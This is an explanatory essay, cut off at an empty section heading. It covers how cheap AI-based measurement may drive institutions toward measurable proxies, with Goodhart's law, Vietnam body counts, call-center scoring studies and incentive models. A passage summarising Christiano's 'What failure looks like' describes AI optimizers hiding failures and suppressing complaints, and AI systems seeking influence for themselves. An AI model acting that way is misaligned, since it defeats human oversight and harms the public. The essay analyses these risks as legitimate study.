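# How cheap AI measurement can push institutions toward measurable proxies

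## The claim and the ideas behind it

Institutions often cannot directly observe whether they are achieving their purpose, so they act on proxies such as test scores for learning, waiting times for good care, and arrests for public safety. When managers pay, promote or punish people based on a proxy, people tend to direct their effort toward it, and it tends to become a less reliable guide. Social scientists have studied this problem since at least the 1970s. Artificial intelligence is relevant because software can now score an essay or a recorded phone call for very little money, and can act on the score without human involvement. The claim is that cheap measurement pushes institutions toward what they can measure and away from goods they cannot, and that it would do so even if the AI had no aims of its own.

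### The body count

The US Army's counting of enemy dead in Vietnam is an example of the problem that didn't involve AI. *No Sure Victory* (Daddis, 2009), a history of how the Army tried to judge its progress, traces the difficulty of doing so to the lack of a front line. Commanders in France in 1944 could look at the ground they had taken, but ground meant little in Vietnam because the insurgents left and came back. At a conference in Honolulu in February 1966, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara and Secretary of State Dean Rusk gave General William Westmoreland, the American commander in Vietnam, several objectives for the year, including increasing the share of the population living in secure areas and killing or capturing enemy soldiers as fast as the other side could field new ones. The last objective, attrition, had an obvious measure. "To obtain the attrition rate, enemy bodies had to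 be counted," Westmoreland's intelligence chief later wrote.

The Americans' goal was a South Vietnam that its own government could hold. A goal here means what an institution is meant to achieve, whether or not anyone can measure it. The number of enemy dead was a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of the goal. Operation Attleboro, in the autumn of 1966, showed how far the two could diverge. American units reported inflicting 1,016 casualties on a Vietcong division in Tay Ninh province, and the general in charge was delighted. But after the first week of November the Vietcong had stopped fighting and withdrawn toward Cambodia. When the Americans left, the Vietcong returned, with their political hold on the villages intact.

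A proxy becomes a target when someone attaches rewards, penalties or decisions to it, and the body count was a target in some places and not in others. At headquarters, according to Askonas (2017), in *A Vicious Entanglement, Part V*, it was one of more than 180 metrics, and Westmoreland's staff were fairly realistic about its flaws. Askonas puts the error in the overall total at no more than 15 or 20 percent. Others put it higher: Scripps News reports that Pentagon officials later admitted to inflation of as much as a third in a claimed total of over 950,000. (Some of the inflation may have offset deaths that the Americans never saw, so the total could be nearer the truth than the reports that went into it.)

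The worse damage happened in the field. Officers there generally held a command for six or twelve months, and winning over a rural district takes much longer. The body count was the one figure a commander could reliably raise before his superiors wrote his evaluation, and it was used to judge the same people who collected it. Some went on needless missions or counted the same dead twice. In Operation Speedy Express, the 9th Division reported 10,899 enemy killed but only 748 weapons found, which suggests false reports, many dead who were not soldiers, or both. Pacification officials were furious at the loss of years of work, but the division's commander, Julian Ewell, was promoted. Askonas thinks the count would have stayed valuable if headquarters could somehow have collected it in secret.

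The officers' own testimony suggests the same. The US Army War College's *Study on Military Professionalism* (1970) drew on 450 officers, who repeatedly described an ambitious commander, soon to move on, "engulfed in producing statistical results". In 1974 Douglas Kinnard, a retired general, sent a questionnaire to 173 generals who had held commands in Vietnam. Jones, a fellow of the War College, reports that 64 percent replied and that 61 percent of those called the counts "often inflated". Both studies surveyed opinion, and the War College team conceded that it could not easily tell cause from effect.

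### Goodhart, Campbell and McNamara

Writers on the subject tend to reach for one of three sayings, and often treat them as interchangeable. They make different claims.

In the 1970s governments were adopting the idea of steering the economy by controlling the money supply, relying on steady relationships in past data. In a paper for a 1975 conference of the Reserve Bank of Australia, the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" as soon as someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". He has called this a "throwaway remark", according to Radix UK's *Goodhart’s Law and the multiple covid cock-ups*. Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart’s Law?*, explains that the law concerns real relationships that depend heavily on the institutions of the time. If a government restricts one kind of money, banks and their customers have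 a reason to invent other kinds that the official measure leaves out, and the old relationship breaks down.

The best-known version of Goodhart's law is by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who wrote in 1997 about the auditing of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." She took the idea from Keith Hoskin, an accounting scholar, and her example was the upper-second degree, which distinguishes students less as everyone comes to expect one. Her wording is broader and more absolute than Goodhart's. It covers any measure, not only relationships that policymakers exploit, and it drops his "tend to". Because the law has been read in so many ways, *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) sorts the failures into four forms.

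Campbell's law, which the American psychologist Donald Campbell published in 1976, holds that the more people use a social indicator for decisions, the more it will attract corruption and the more it will tend to "distort and corrupt the social processes" it was set up to track. In Goodhart's case a central bank loses a forecasting tool, but Campbell argued that the thing being measured gets worse too. He thought achievement tests could be good indicators under ordinary teaching, but that once scores became the goal of teaching, they would lose their value as indicators and damage the education as well. Because his law is a matter of degree, an indicator that has little influence on decisions may do little harm.

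The McNamara fallacy is a mistake in how people interpret measurements. Daniel Yankelovich, an opinion researcher, coined the term in a 1971 speech to marketing executives and described it in four steps. First, people measure whatever is easy to measure, which is fine in itself. Second, they disregard what is hard to measure or give it an arbitrary value. Third, they presume that it is not very important. Finally, they say that it does not exist. This can happen even when the measurements are accurate and nobody cheats or responds to an incentive. A ban on rewards and penalties would therefore remove most of what worried Goodhart and Campbell, but it would not prevent the McNamara fallacy.

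The McNamara fallacy only partly describes the Vietnam War, which gave it its name. In one well-known story, McNamara penciled the feelings of rural Vietnamese onto his list of metrics at the urging of General Edward Lansdale, then erased them because he could not measure them. Yet the command in Saigon went on to collect statistics on hamlet security and popular opinion, and processed them on IBM mainframes. Daddis argues that the Army did not look only at body counts, as is commonly believed. He thinks it collected too many figures, rarely connected them to its strategy, and so in effect "measured nothing". Likewise, using AI to measure more things would not solve this problem if nobody has decided which measurements bear on the goal.

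### Legibility

Measurement can also change what it measures when no one is gaming it, meaning raising the measured result in ways that do not serve the goal. The political scientist James C. Scott gives the classic example in *Seeing Like a State* (1998). In the late eighteenth century, officials in Prussia and Saxony wanted to know how much revenue their forests could yield each year. Their foresters sorted the trees on sample plots into size classes and used tables to work out how much wood the whole forest held. The tables left out the fodder, fruit, bark, resin and medicinal plants that villagers took from the same woods. Scott calls what the officials gained "legibility", a simplified, standardized form in which an administration can see and compare what it governs.

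The foresters then replanted to match the tables. They cleared the underbrush and planted trees of one species, often Norway spruce, all the same age and in straight rows. This forest was easy to count, manage and sell, and the first crop did very well, partly because it used soil that the old mixed forest had built up. The second crop did much worse. By then about a century had passed, and foresters were putting up nesting boxes and raising ant colonies to replace some of what earlier foresters had cleared away.

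Neither Goodhart's law nor Campbell's fully explains what happened to the forest, because trees do not respond to incentives. The administration tracked only timber and remade the forest to supply timber and nothing else, and its own accounts showed success for decades. Scott uses the story as a parable, and it is not evidence about schools or hospitals. But it adds a mechanism that the three sayings leave out, in which an institution reshapes what it manages to fit what it measures, and it gives a reason to expect the harm to show up late.

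### The argument as a chain

With these ideas in hand, the argument about AI comes apart into seven steps, each of which could fail.

1. AI lowers the cost of measuring. A supervisor who used to listen to a few calls a week can have software score all of them. The step fails if AI makes hard-to-measure goods just as much cheaper to assess, for example by reading thousands of patients' own accounts of their care. The balance would then stay where it was, or improve.

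2. Institutions reward more of what they measure. A number that is already on the screen, and that allows comparison between people, is a convenient basis for a bonus or a contract. But managers can keep it for diagnosis. Knowledge at Wharton contrasts a police department that uses crime reports to decide where to send its cars with a management that uses measurements to reward and punish, and expects gaming only from the second. If new numbers stay with the people who do the work, the chain stops here.

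3. Effort follows the reward. Time and attention move from unrewarded duties to rewarded ones, which is called effort diversion. This would be false where the rewards are too small to matter, where professional pride holds people to the whole job, or where doing the rewarded task well also gets the unrewarded one done.

4. The proxy parts from the goal. For this to be false, there must be no cheap way of raising the number except by serving the goal. A few measures come close: it is hard to improve a swimmer's time without making her swim faster. Most measures of teaching, care or policing are not like that.

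5. Automated decisions remove the people who would notice. When a score triggers the refusal or the dismissal directly, no one with discretion, meaning the room to interpret a case and depart from the rule, looks at what the score missed. The step fails if such people keep the time and authority to overrule the score. It also fails if they never made any difference, and here Vietnam is awkward, since plenty of officers noticed and the count went on.

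6. The metric redefines the purpose. People who have worked under a number for years start to describe success in its terms, and newcomers learn nothing else (the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's name for this is value capture). It would be false if members of the institution kept an independent idea of what it is for. Most of Kinnard's generals evidently had.

7. Correction comes too late. By now budgets, careers and contracts depend on the metric, and the records that might show the failure are mostly records of the metric. Elections, scandals, departing customers or independent audits can break this step if they come early enough. Those who write about gradual disempowerment, the possibility that humans slowly lose influence over their own institutions as AI takes over the work, doubt that they will.

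The result would be drift, a gradual shift of an institution's effort and aims toward its proxies that nobody decided on. If each of the seven steps had an 80 percent chance of holding and they were independent, the whole chain would hold about 21 percent of the time. They are unlikely to be independent, since an institution that ties large rewards to its numbers will probably also be slow to give them up. The first four steps are enough for ordinary damage, in which unmeasured work suffers and the numbers become misleading. The last three would make the damage lasting.

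This process doesn't require an AI with goals of its own. Managers attach the rewards, employees respond to them, and officials defend the figures their budgets depend on. The software produces a number and, at the fifth step, carries out a rule when the number crosses a threshold. A clerk with a stopwatch could do both, more slowly and at greater cost. The Army went through several of the steps with mainframes and typed reports, and even then correction was difficult. Westmoreland's successor, Creighton Abrams, considered population security the right measure, but according to Daddis he never revised the metrics. AI makes measurement cheaper and faster. If the cost of measuring was never what held institutions back, the older worry about targets still applies, but there is reason to doubt that AI adds much to it.

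### "You get what you measure"

Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend), gave an early version of the argument for AI in a post on the forum LessWrong, *What failure looks like* (paulfchristiano, 2019). In his first example, someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many kinds of persuasion and keep whatever works. Trial and error gives no signal of success to someone helping Bob work out whether he *should* vote for Alice, so the helper has to understand what makes a good outcome. Christiano listed similar pairs, such as reducing reported crime and preventing crime. He argued that the measurable goal in each pair is already easier to pursue, and that machine learning will widen the gap because it can search enormous numbers of strategies for those that move the measure.

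He expected the proxies to track the real goals for a time and then stop. Police forces, for example, would reduce complaints and raise the public's reported sense of security, but eventually they would do so by hiding their failures and suppressing complaints. People would keep repairing the proxies until the system became too complicated for them to fix by reasoning about it, and there might never be a moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong.

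Christiano's version follows the same outline as the seven steps, but in it AI systems do the optimizing. They find the strategies, their trial and error outcompetes human deliberation, and late attempts at reform run into what he calls the "collective optimization of millions of optimizers pursuing simple goals". In the institutional version, people with careers and budgets do the optimizing, and AI need only make measurement cheap and decisions automatic. This premise is weaker, and evidence about targets from before AI can partly test it. It also supports a weaker conclusion, that institutions pursue their metrics and neglect their goals, whereas Christiano's story ends with humanity unable to steer its own future. The second half of his post, on AI systems that seek influence for themselves, has no counterpart in the institutional argument.

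Christiano wrote that machine learning would amplify "existing institutional and social dynamics that already favor easily-measured goals", and that for a while the effects would look much like corporate lobbying. One reader asked whether he was describing a future catastrophe or current events. Another, Donald Hobson, imagined a traffic system that sends cars round in circles so that they never count as stuck, and a crime-reduction system that makes the report form longer so that fewer people fill it in. He expected humans to catch such tricks quickly and switch off or patch the system, and he doubted that the pressure would be much worse than that of modern capitalism. But a police department can lengthen a form without AI, and then the officials who would have to catch the trick would benefit from the improved figures.

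## What AI makes cheaper to measure, and how well it measures

How much AI adds to the old problem with targets depends partly on whether cost was what limited measurement, and to some extent it was. The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, surveyed managers in six of them about software that instructs, monitors or evaluates workers. Managers whose firms had no such software most often gave high cost as the reason. Besides the software, the cost of measurement includes observing the work, judging it and recording the judgment, and AI has cut the cost of some of these tasks much more than others.

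### From a phone call to a dashboard

Measuring work at scale takes five steps: recording what happened, classifying it, scoring it, aggregating the scores, and displaying the results to decision-makers. In a bank's call center, that means storing the call, noting that the customer rang about a lost card, scoring how well the employee handled the call, averaging a month of scores, and putting the average on a supervisor's screen.

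Aggregating and displaying data became cheap long ago. A spreadsheet can now do what the Army in Vietnam needed mainframes for. Phone systems and cameras have recorded sound and pictures cheaply for decades, but a manager who wanted to know what the recordings contained had to pay someone to listen or watch. Speech recognition removes much of that expense by turning sound into text. Computer vision, software that identifies objects and movements in images, turns video into a list of events that a database can hold.

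Language models have made the biggest difference to classifying and scoring calls, because these steps used to need a person who understood what the caller said. *LLM-Based Insight Extraction for Contact Center Analytics and Cost-Efficient Deployment* (Embar, Mehlinger and colleagues, 2025) describes a Cisco system in which a language model works out why each customer called. Other software then groups these reasons into topics, sorts new calls and detects trends. To score a call, reviewers traditionally fill in a form with questions such as whether the employee greeted the customer. A language model can answer the same questions from a transcript and write coaching notes for the employee.

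People still have to write the questions and check the answers. The consultancy McKinsey, in *AI mastery in customer care*, advises call centers to test a model's scores against a validation set and keep refining them. But a company pays for most of this work once per question, whereas it used to pay a reviewer for every call.

### Scoring every call

Call-center reviewers typically check less than 5 percent of calls by hand, according to *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar, 2026). Webex, which sells call-center software, says in *The Quality Intelligence Revolution* that the share is often under 1 percent in the deployments it sees.

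The closest thing to a price comparison is in *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (2026), which audits AI systems that talk with callers. A trained person needs six to eight minutes to rate a five-minute conversation on eight dimensions. With three people rating each conversation, a weekly batch of 100 takes about 35 hours, most of a full-time job. Two audio models rate the same batch for a few dollars. By the paper's rough internal estimate, using the models costs about a hundredth as much, even if people still review the two most disputed dimensions in full and a tenth of the rest. The estimate is for conversations with software, but the arithmetic should be similar for calls handled by employees.

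The researchers care more about auditing more conversations than about saving money. They think they could audit 1,000 conversations a week without hiring more raters. Auditing that many by the old method would take 350 hours a week, the work of nearly nine full-time raters.

This extra volume helps less than it seems to in judging a call center as a whole. A random sample of 400 calls can estimate the share that employees handled properly, with a typical error of about two percentage points. Webex complains that reviewers tend to hear the easy calls, so scores stay high while problems are missed, but choosing calls at random would fix that without AI.

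Managers can learn more about individual employees when AI scores every call. Suppose an employee usually handles 80 percent of calls properly and takes 200 calls in a week. If a reviewer checks ten of them, the estimate of that rate will typically be off by about 13 points, which is too much to tell a good employee from an average one. Checking all 200 reduces the typical error to about 3 points, if the scoring itself is accurate. Managers can then compare employees week by week, which bonus schemes and rankings require and small samples don't reliably allow.

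### How many employers use these tools

An OECD survey published in 2025 asked more than 6,000 mid-level managers in France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Japan and the United States whether their firms used any of fifteen kinds of tool, from software that assigns shifts to leaderboards of staff performance. *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections*, a summary by TUAC, the trade unions' advisory committee to the OECD, adds a figure for firms that monitor what their workers say or write.

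| Percentage of managers whose firms use the tool | United States | Four European countries | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the fifteen | 90 | 79 | 40 |
| Tools that instruct workers | 90 | 69 | 25 |
| Tools that monitor workers | 90 | 67 | 32 |
| Tools that evaluate workers | 90 | 35 | 11 |
| Monitoring of conversations and messages | 55 | 6 | 8 |

According to the OECD's *AI and work*, 76 percent of American managers said their firms had ten or more of the fifteen tools, while European firms most often had between three and five. These numbers are high partly because the definition is broad. It includes tools that don't use AI, and a firm with a single scheduling program counts as an adopter.

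Surveys of workers give lower figures, since workers report only what affects them. *Digital monitoring, algorithmic management and the platformisation of work in the EU* (2025) presents a survey that the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, ran in every member state in 2024 and 2025. The sample was over 70,000, according to Digital Watch's *Most EU workers now rely on digital tools and AI*. The survey found that employers automatically monitor the hours of 37 percent of workers and watch the activities of 14 percent through cameras. Software allocates shifts to 24 percent and tasks to 21 percent. Social Europe's *The Algorithmic Workplace* (2025), which also covers the survey, reports that employers monitor the calls or emails of 12 percent.

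Estimates of how common algorithmic management is vary a good deal with the survey questions. A study for the European Parliament's research service, EPRS (2025), cites one survey in which the practice affects 42.3 percent of EU workers and another in which it affects 51.3 percent. Findings on where it is most common also differ. Denmark has the highest share in the first survey, at 70 percent, but the Joint Research Centre found the practice most frequent in Spain, Poland, Ireland and Romania.

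There is more agreement that employers collect data more often than they automate decisions. The Joint Research Centre found digital monitoring to be much more common than algorithmic management, and EPRS concludes that most current tools help human managers instead of replacing them. Desmarais (2025) reports in Euronews on a study for the European Commission, which found that a quarter of European workplaces had automated some decisions managers used to make. Measurement goes furthest in online platform work. Of the platform workers who answered the survey in Eurofound's *Algorithmic control*, three-quarters reported constant time tracking, two-thirds monitoring of their communications, and half surveillance of their screens.

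Public administration is one of the sectors where the Joint Research Centre found high levels of activity monitoring, which covers computer use, calls, emails and internet use. But these surveys are about how employers manage staff, so they don't show how often governments use AI to rate the clinics, schools or benefit offices they run.

### Sharper counts and new counts

Cheaper measurement can have two effects, which people often conflate when they argue about AI. Employers can measure more precisely what they already counted, such as hours worked and calls completed. They can also measure what nobody counted, such as whether a customer got sound advice or whether a nurse was kind. These effects should push incentives in different directions. More precise measures of work that was already visible make it easier to reward that work and neglect everything else, while new measures can bring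 some of the neglected work into view.

A call center that uses software to score every call may be improving an existing measure by applying the questions reviewers used to ask about only a few calls. It may also be trying to measure something new if it adds a question it had never tried to assess, such as whether the employee understood the customer's problem.

So far, European firms seem to be mostly sharpening existing measures. Two-thirds of managers in the four European countries surveyed reported some kind of monitoring tool, but only 6 percent reported monitoring of conversations and messages. In the United States, 55 percent did, so employers there have gone further toward measuring what workers say. The OECD found that European firms preferred tools that track work time, task completion or speed to tools that collect data from phone conversations, health information or location.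 It published these results in early 2025, and language models have since become much better at judging conversations, so the balance may have shifted.

There is a strong case that AI can help institutions measure things that used to be out of reach. Hospitals track waiting times because they are easy to record, though few people think a short wait is the same thing as good care. Reading ten thousand letters from patients used to be too expensive, but a language model could read them all and estimate how many patients went home without understanding their medication or felt that nobody had listened. Those estimates would be closer to the goal of good care than waiting times are. A model could also analyze complaints to a housing office, a social worker's case notes or recordings of lessons.

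AI measures would also be more flexible. An institution could ask thirty questions where it once tracked one number, and improving thirty answers without doing better work should be harder than improving one number. It could replace a question once its answers stopped being informative, without rebuilding its data systems. It could also use the answers to find problems without tying rewards to them. Officials would have less of an excuse for the McNamara fallacy. If language models can do this well, AI could make institutions less dependent on crude proxies, and the argument that cheap measurement causes drift would fail at its first step.

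### How model ratings compare with human ones

Language models do well at classification. In *Operationalising Multi-Dimensional Evaluation for Conversational Agents* (2026), four trained annotators labeled 12,980 records of retail conversations by what the customer wanted and which products the conversation concerned. An automated system matched their labels with an F1 score of 0.93, where 1 is perfect and missed cases and false alarms both lower the score. Only one person labeled each record, so we can't tell how often two people would have agreed. The result also concerns what the customer wanted, which is much easier to determine than how well the company served her.

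*MisconceptDialogue* (2026) comes closer to measuring quality. It tested how well language models judge dialogues in which AI tutors teach mathematics. Three people with university degrees and some mathematical training rated 100 clear-cut dialogues and 100 borderline ones without seeing the models' verdicts. Cohen's kappa measures agreement between raters, with 0 meaning they agree as often as expected by chance and 1 meaning they always agree. Pairs of human raters averaged 0.51 on the clear-cut dialogues and 0.55 on the borderline ones. Against the human raters' majority verdict, GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, scored 0.85 and 0.74, and one of Google's small models scored 0.91 and 0.87.

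The comparison is a little unfair to the humans, because a majority of three is steadier than any one person, so a model that tracks the majority will look better than two individuals. Even so, GPT-5-mini disagreed with the majority on only three of the 100 clear-cut dialogues. Its kappa is 0.85 and not 0.97 because most of those dialogues received the same verdict, so chance alone would have produced agreement on about 80 of them. The model would be useful to a school that could never afford three raters per lesson.

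But models from different companies hardly agreed on scores, which the study attributes to different standards. If a college switched suppliers, its teaching scores could rise or fall with no change in the teaching. The raters judged the dialogue, including the quality of the reasoning and whether the tutor gave away the answer, but they did not test what a student remembered a month later.

The most direct evidence about workplaces is less encouraging. Mayilvaghanan and colleagues had 18 language models answer 30 yes-or-no questions about 3,000 real call-center transcripts from 12 industries, including finance and healthcare. They balanced the questions so guessing would be right half the time. The best model answered about 94 percent correctly and the worst about 66 percent.

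The researchers then changed details that should not matter and counted how often verdicts flipped between yes and no. Between 5.4 and 13 percent flipped, depending on the model. Swapping the employee's name for one that suggested another ethnicity flipped about 6 percent on average, and adding cues such as a few words of Spanish raised that to nearly 10 percent. Making an apology more effusive or a greeting more formal flipped 7 to 8 percent, even though the employee solved the same problem. An employee could therefore improve her score by learning which phrases the model scores higher, without helping anyone more.

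Information about an employee's past affected the models' judgments most, with flip rates as high as 16.4 percent. When the models saw earlier coaching notes, such as a remark that the employee needed more empathy, their scores for needed improvement moved by about 26 points out of 100 on average. If a company supplies such notes as background, one bad month could therefore bias the next month's ratings. Telling the models to be fair helped only modestly. Larger models were generally fairer, but more accurate models were not reliably fairer.

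Some flips may not be errors. The researchers used another language model to check that the altered transcripts meant the same as the originals, and that check could have missed real differences. A warmer apology might also reasonably change the answer to a question about empathy. The researchers work for Observe.AI, which sells automated call scoring, so they have an interest in the subject, though no obvious interest in showing that such scoring goes wrong. They acknowledge that human reviewers are also inconsistent and biased, and the models' flip rate does not show that people would do better.

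AI changes how errors add up. A tired reviewer's mistakes are partly random and tend to cancel out over many calls. If a model gives lower scores for a certain accent or an abrupt manner, it does so on every call, so the employee's average stays wrong however many calls go into it. Scoring every call removes the error that came from small samples but leaves the model's bias, and the resulting score looks more precise than the old one.

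A transcript may also lack what the manager most wants to know. McKinsey tells call centers to distinguish between questions that a model can answer from the conversation alone and questions that need other data. Finding out whether the customer's problem stayed solved often requires other data. In *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment at the Chinese company Alibaba, AI assistance made customer-service employees faster and raised their customers' ratings. It did not reduce how often customers had to come back, which was the study's objective measure of quality. Among the fifth of employees who had been the best before the experiment, both ratings and repeat contacts got worse. The AI was helping with the work, not rating it, but the result shows that customers can like a conversation more without having their problems solved more often.

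A measure is valid to the extent that it captures what it is meant to capture. A model can match human reviewers perfectly on whether an employee acknowledged a customer's concern, and the answer will still be a proxy for good service. For the hopeful case to hold, the new measures must track the goal better than the old ones did, and keep doing so once people know that they matter. The studies of call centers and AI tutors show that language models can apply a checklist about as well as people in some settings and noticeably worse in others. None of them tested ratings of nurses, social workers or benefit officers, whose work would gain the most if the hopeful case is right.

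### Cheap scores and expensive checks

In *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), the economists Christian Catalini, Xiang Hui and Jane Wu build a theory around the difference between producing something and checking it. They argue that whether machines can take over a task depends on whether people can measure it, not on its complexity or prestige. They also claim that AI is "an engine for expanding measurement itself", because it turns things that nobody had recorded in usable form into structured data. They expect this reaching effect to continue.

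Their model compares two costs for each task:

- The cost to automate is the task's complexity divided by the product of computing power and available knowledge, both public and private. More computing power makes every task cheaper to automate.
- The cost to verify is the expert's wage, multiplied by the time it takes for the true result to show, divided by the expert's experience. A programmer finds out in milliseconds whether her code compiles, while an investor in new companies may wait years to learn whether she chose well.

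Experience makes checking faster because an expert can often foresee a result without waiting for it. But more experienced experts also earn more. If a reviewer with twice the experience of another takes half the time but earns more than twice the wage, each of her checks costs more.

The "measurability gap" is the share of tasks that firms can automate for less than the cost of human labor, minus the share that they can verify for less than they are willing to spend. Catalini and colleagues expect it to widen because computing power keeps growing while human time stays fixed. Firms would then deploy more work that satisfies measurable proxies but that nobody has properly checked. Catalini and colleagues also warn against using AI to check AI, since the two may share the same blind spots.

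The gap between the share of tasks firms can afford to automate and the share they can afford to verify can understate the problem. Suppose firms can afford to automate 60 percent of tasks and verify 50 percent, but only 30 percent are in both groups. The gap is 10 points, yet firms could automate 30 percent of all tasks without being able to check them. The gap is smaller than that because another 20 percent of tasks are affordable to verify but not to automate.

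These conclusions come from a model and are not empirical findings. The authors call its predictions testable, but the equations assume much of what the model predicts. The formula for automation includes computing power and the formula for verification does not, so the gap must widen if computing power grows and nothing else changes. The definitions have a similar effect. When a method of checking becomes measurable, the authors reclassify it as ordinary execution, so whatever remains for human verifiers is unmeasured by definition. They also describe ways to narrow the gap, including tools that condense what AI systems did into a form that experts can review. The hopeful case depends on such tools improving quickly.

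Catalini and colleagues focus mainly on AI systems that carry out work, but their distinction also applies to AI systems that measure it, because someone has to check the ratings too. Software can score a conversation about a pension within minutes, but it may take twenty years to find out whether the advice was good. During that time, the adviser's employer may pay bonuses based on the scores.

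## How rewarding measured work draws effort from unmeasured duties

A pension company that pays its advisers by their call scores wants both good scores and good advice, but for years it can see only the scores. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) built the standard economic model of this problem in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, to explain why so many employees earn a fixed wage when economic theory recommended bonuses. Most earlier models gave the worker a single task, so a bonus made her do more of it, and the main drawback was the risk to her income. Holmstrom and Milgrom gave her several tasks, so a bonus on one also draws her attention away from the others.

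### One measured task and one unmeasured

Let the adviser's first task be getting through calls, which software counts. Her second is taking care over the advice, which nobody measures. The model has these quantities:

- e1 and e2 are her effort on calls and on care, counted from what she would do on a fixed wage.
- p1 and p2 are what a unit of each effort is worth to the company.
- g is how far the two tasks compete for her attention. At 0 they don't compete at all, and at 1 only her total effort matters to her, so she doesn't mind which task it goes to.
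- s is the noise in the measurement of calls, meaning the variance of its random error.
- r is her aversion to risk.

People on a fixed wage still work, and Holmstrom and Milgrom account for this by assuming that a worker takes some pleasure in working up to a certain point and needs an incentive only to go beyond it. In their model, zero effort therefore means ordinary conscientious work, and negative effort means less than that.

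The company pays her a fixed sum plus a1 for each unit of measured output, so a1 is the incentive strength. Many employers instead pay a lump sum for hitting a target, but this invites gaming, as Holmström (2016) explains in his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*. A salesperson who has already hit this month's target, or has no hope of hitting it, will try to push her remaining sales into next month. A constant rate removes this incentive because every sale earns her the same amount whenever she makes it.

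The best reward follows in four steps.

1. Extra effort costs the adviser ½e1² + ½e2² + g·e1·e2. Because of the last term, each task becomes more tiring the more she does of the other. She raises her effort on calls until the next unit costs her as much as it earns, which gives a1 = e1 + g·e2. Care earns her nothing, so she adjusts it until 0 = e2 + g·e1.

2. Solving the two equations gives e1 = a1 / (1 − g²) and e2 = −g·e1. For every unit of effort she adds on calls, she withdraws g units of care.

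3. The surplus that she and the company share is p1·e1 + p2·e2, minus the cost of her effort, minus ½·r·s·a1². The last amount is what the company must pay her to accept an income that depends partly on luck. The fixed sum only divides the surplus between them.

4. The reward that makes this surplus as large as possible is

a1 = (p1 − g·p2) / (1 + r·s·(1 − g²))

The numerator is the value of one more unit of effort on calls, minus the value of the care it displaces. The denominator shrinks the reward when the count is noisy or the adviser dislikes risk. If g·p2 is greater than p1, the best reward is negative, and the company would want to pay her to handle fewer calls. Few employers could do that, because she could lower her count without effort and collect the money. The others would do best to attach no reward to calls, even if they could count them perfectly.

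### An employer who forgets the second task

Suppose care is worth twice as much as calls, so p1 = 1 and p2 = 2, and g = 0.5. An extra unit of effort on calls is worth 1, but it displaces half a unit of care, which is also worth 1, so the best reward for calls is zero. A company that values both tasks will therefore pay a fixed wage, however well it can count calls. Its surplus is then 0, which is the baseline for all the other figures.

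The table compares company managers who leave care out of the calculation, setting p2 to zero, with managers who include it. "Noisy" means that r·s = 1 for a task, and "exact" means that r·s = 0.

| What the company does | Reward for calls | Reward for care | Change in effort on calls | Change in care | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pays a fixed wage | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Forgets care, noisy count of calls | 0.57 | 0 | +0.76 | −0.38 | −0.38 |
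| Forgets care, exact count of calls | 1 | 0 | +1.33 | −0.67 | −0.67 |
| Rewards both, exact count of calls, noisy measure of care | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | +1 | 1 |
| Rewards both, exact measures of both | 1 | 2 | 0 | +2 | 2 |

The forgetful company loses more when its count improves. While the count was noisy, the cost of compensating advisers for risk held the reward down to 0.57. An exact count removes that risk, so the managers raise the reward to 1, which pulls more effort away from care. The extra calls are worth 1.33, but so is the lost care, so the company loses the 0.67 it pays for the additional effort. Its records don't show this loss, and managers who value care at zero would calculate a gain of the same size.

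The same algebra shows that a company that ignores care still comes out ahead if g·p2 is less than half of p1, and a better count of calls then increases its gain. So the damage depends on how much the displaced work is worth, and the company has no figures for that.

A better count of calls cannot hurt a company that still values careful work, because the company can always choose not to reward the count. Cheaper measurement does harm here only when it is uneven across tasks and managers also forget what they can't measure. In the algebra, they give the unmeasured task a value of zero, which is the McNamara fallacy.

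The two bottom rows support the optimists about AI. Even a noisy measure of care raises the surplus from 0 to 1, half of what perfect measurement would achieve, while the most accurate count of calls adds nothing by itself. So a company would gain more from software that roughly assesses its advisers' advice than from software that counts their calls more exactly. But the model assumes random error that averages out and that the adviser can't influence. The call-scoring models made a different kind of error when they changed their verdicts after an employee worded her apology more effusively.

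### An exact count of the wrong thing

George Baker, an economist at Harvard, showed that even when a measure has no noise and the worker doesn't mind risk, it can cause trouble if it rewards something other than what the employer values. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that Baker's case fits their own model, and that their results don't depend on risk aversion. The largest loss in the table also comes where there is no risk.

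In an example from Holmström's lecture, an employee can raise her measured output through real work or manipulation. The measure adds the two together, but only real work is worth anything to the employer. Suppose that e units of either effort cost her ½e², regardless of how much she does of the other. At a reward of 1 per unit, she does one unit of each. The employer gets 1 in value and the two efforts together cost 1, so the surplus is zero. Halving the reward to 0.5 gives a surplus of 0.25, the best this measure allows. An employer who could pay for real work alone would get 0.5. More precise measurement would not help, because the measure already has no error. A distaste for manipulation would help, since she would then do less of it at any given reward.

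Holmström's real example is the Wells Fargo scandal. Branch managers had strong incentives to sell existing customers additional products, such as credit lines, and the bank measured their performance daily. As it tightened its sales goals, some managers opened accounts for customers without telling them. By the figures Holmström cites, the accounts earned the bank only $2.6 million and cost customers about $2.50 per account. The bank paid $185 million in penalties, thousands of employees were fired or resigned, and the chief executive, John Stumpf, eventually resigned. Holmström thinks the damage to the bank's reputation cost it far more than the penalties.

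The bank's count was not noisy in the model's sense. The accounts existed, so a more frequent or more precise tally would still have included them. Measuring activity in the accounts might have exposed the scheme early, because there was no real activity. Holmström uses this one scandal to illustrate a theory, so we can't tell from it how often strong sales incentives end this way or how much the daily measurement added to the pressure of the goals themselves.

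### Bonuses in Chinese factories

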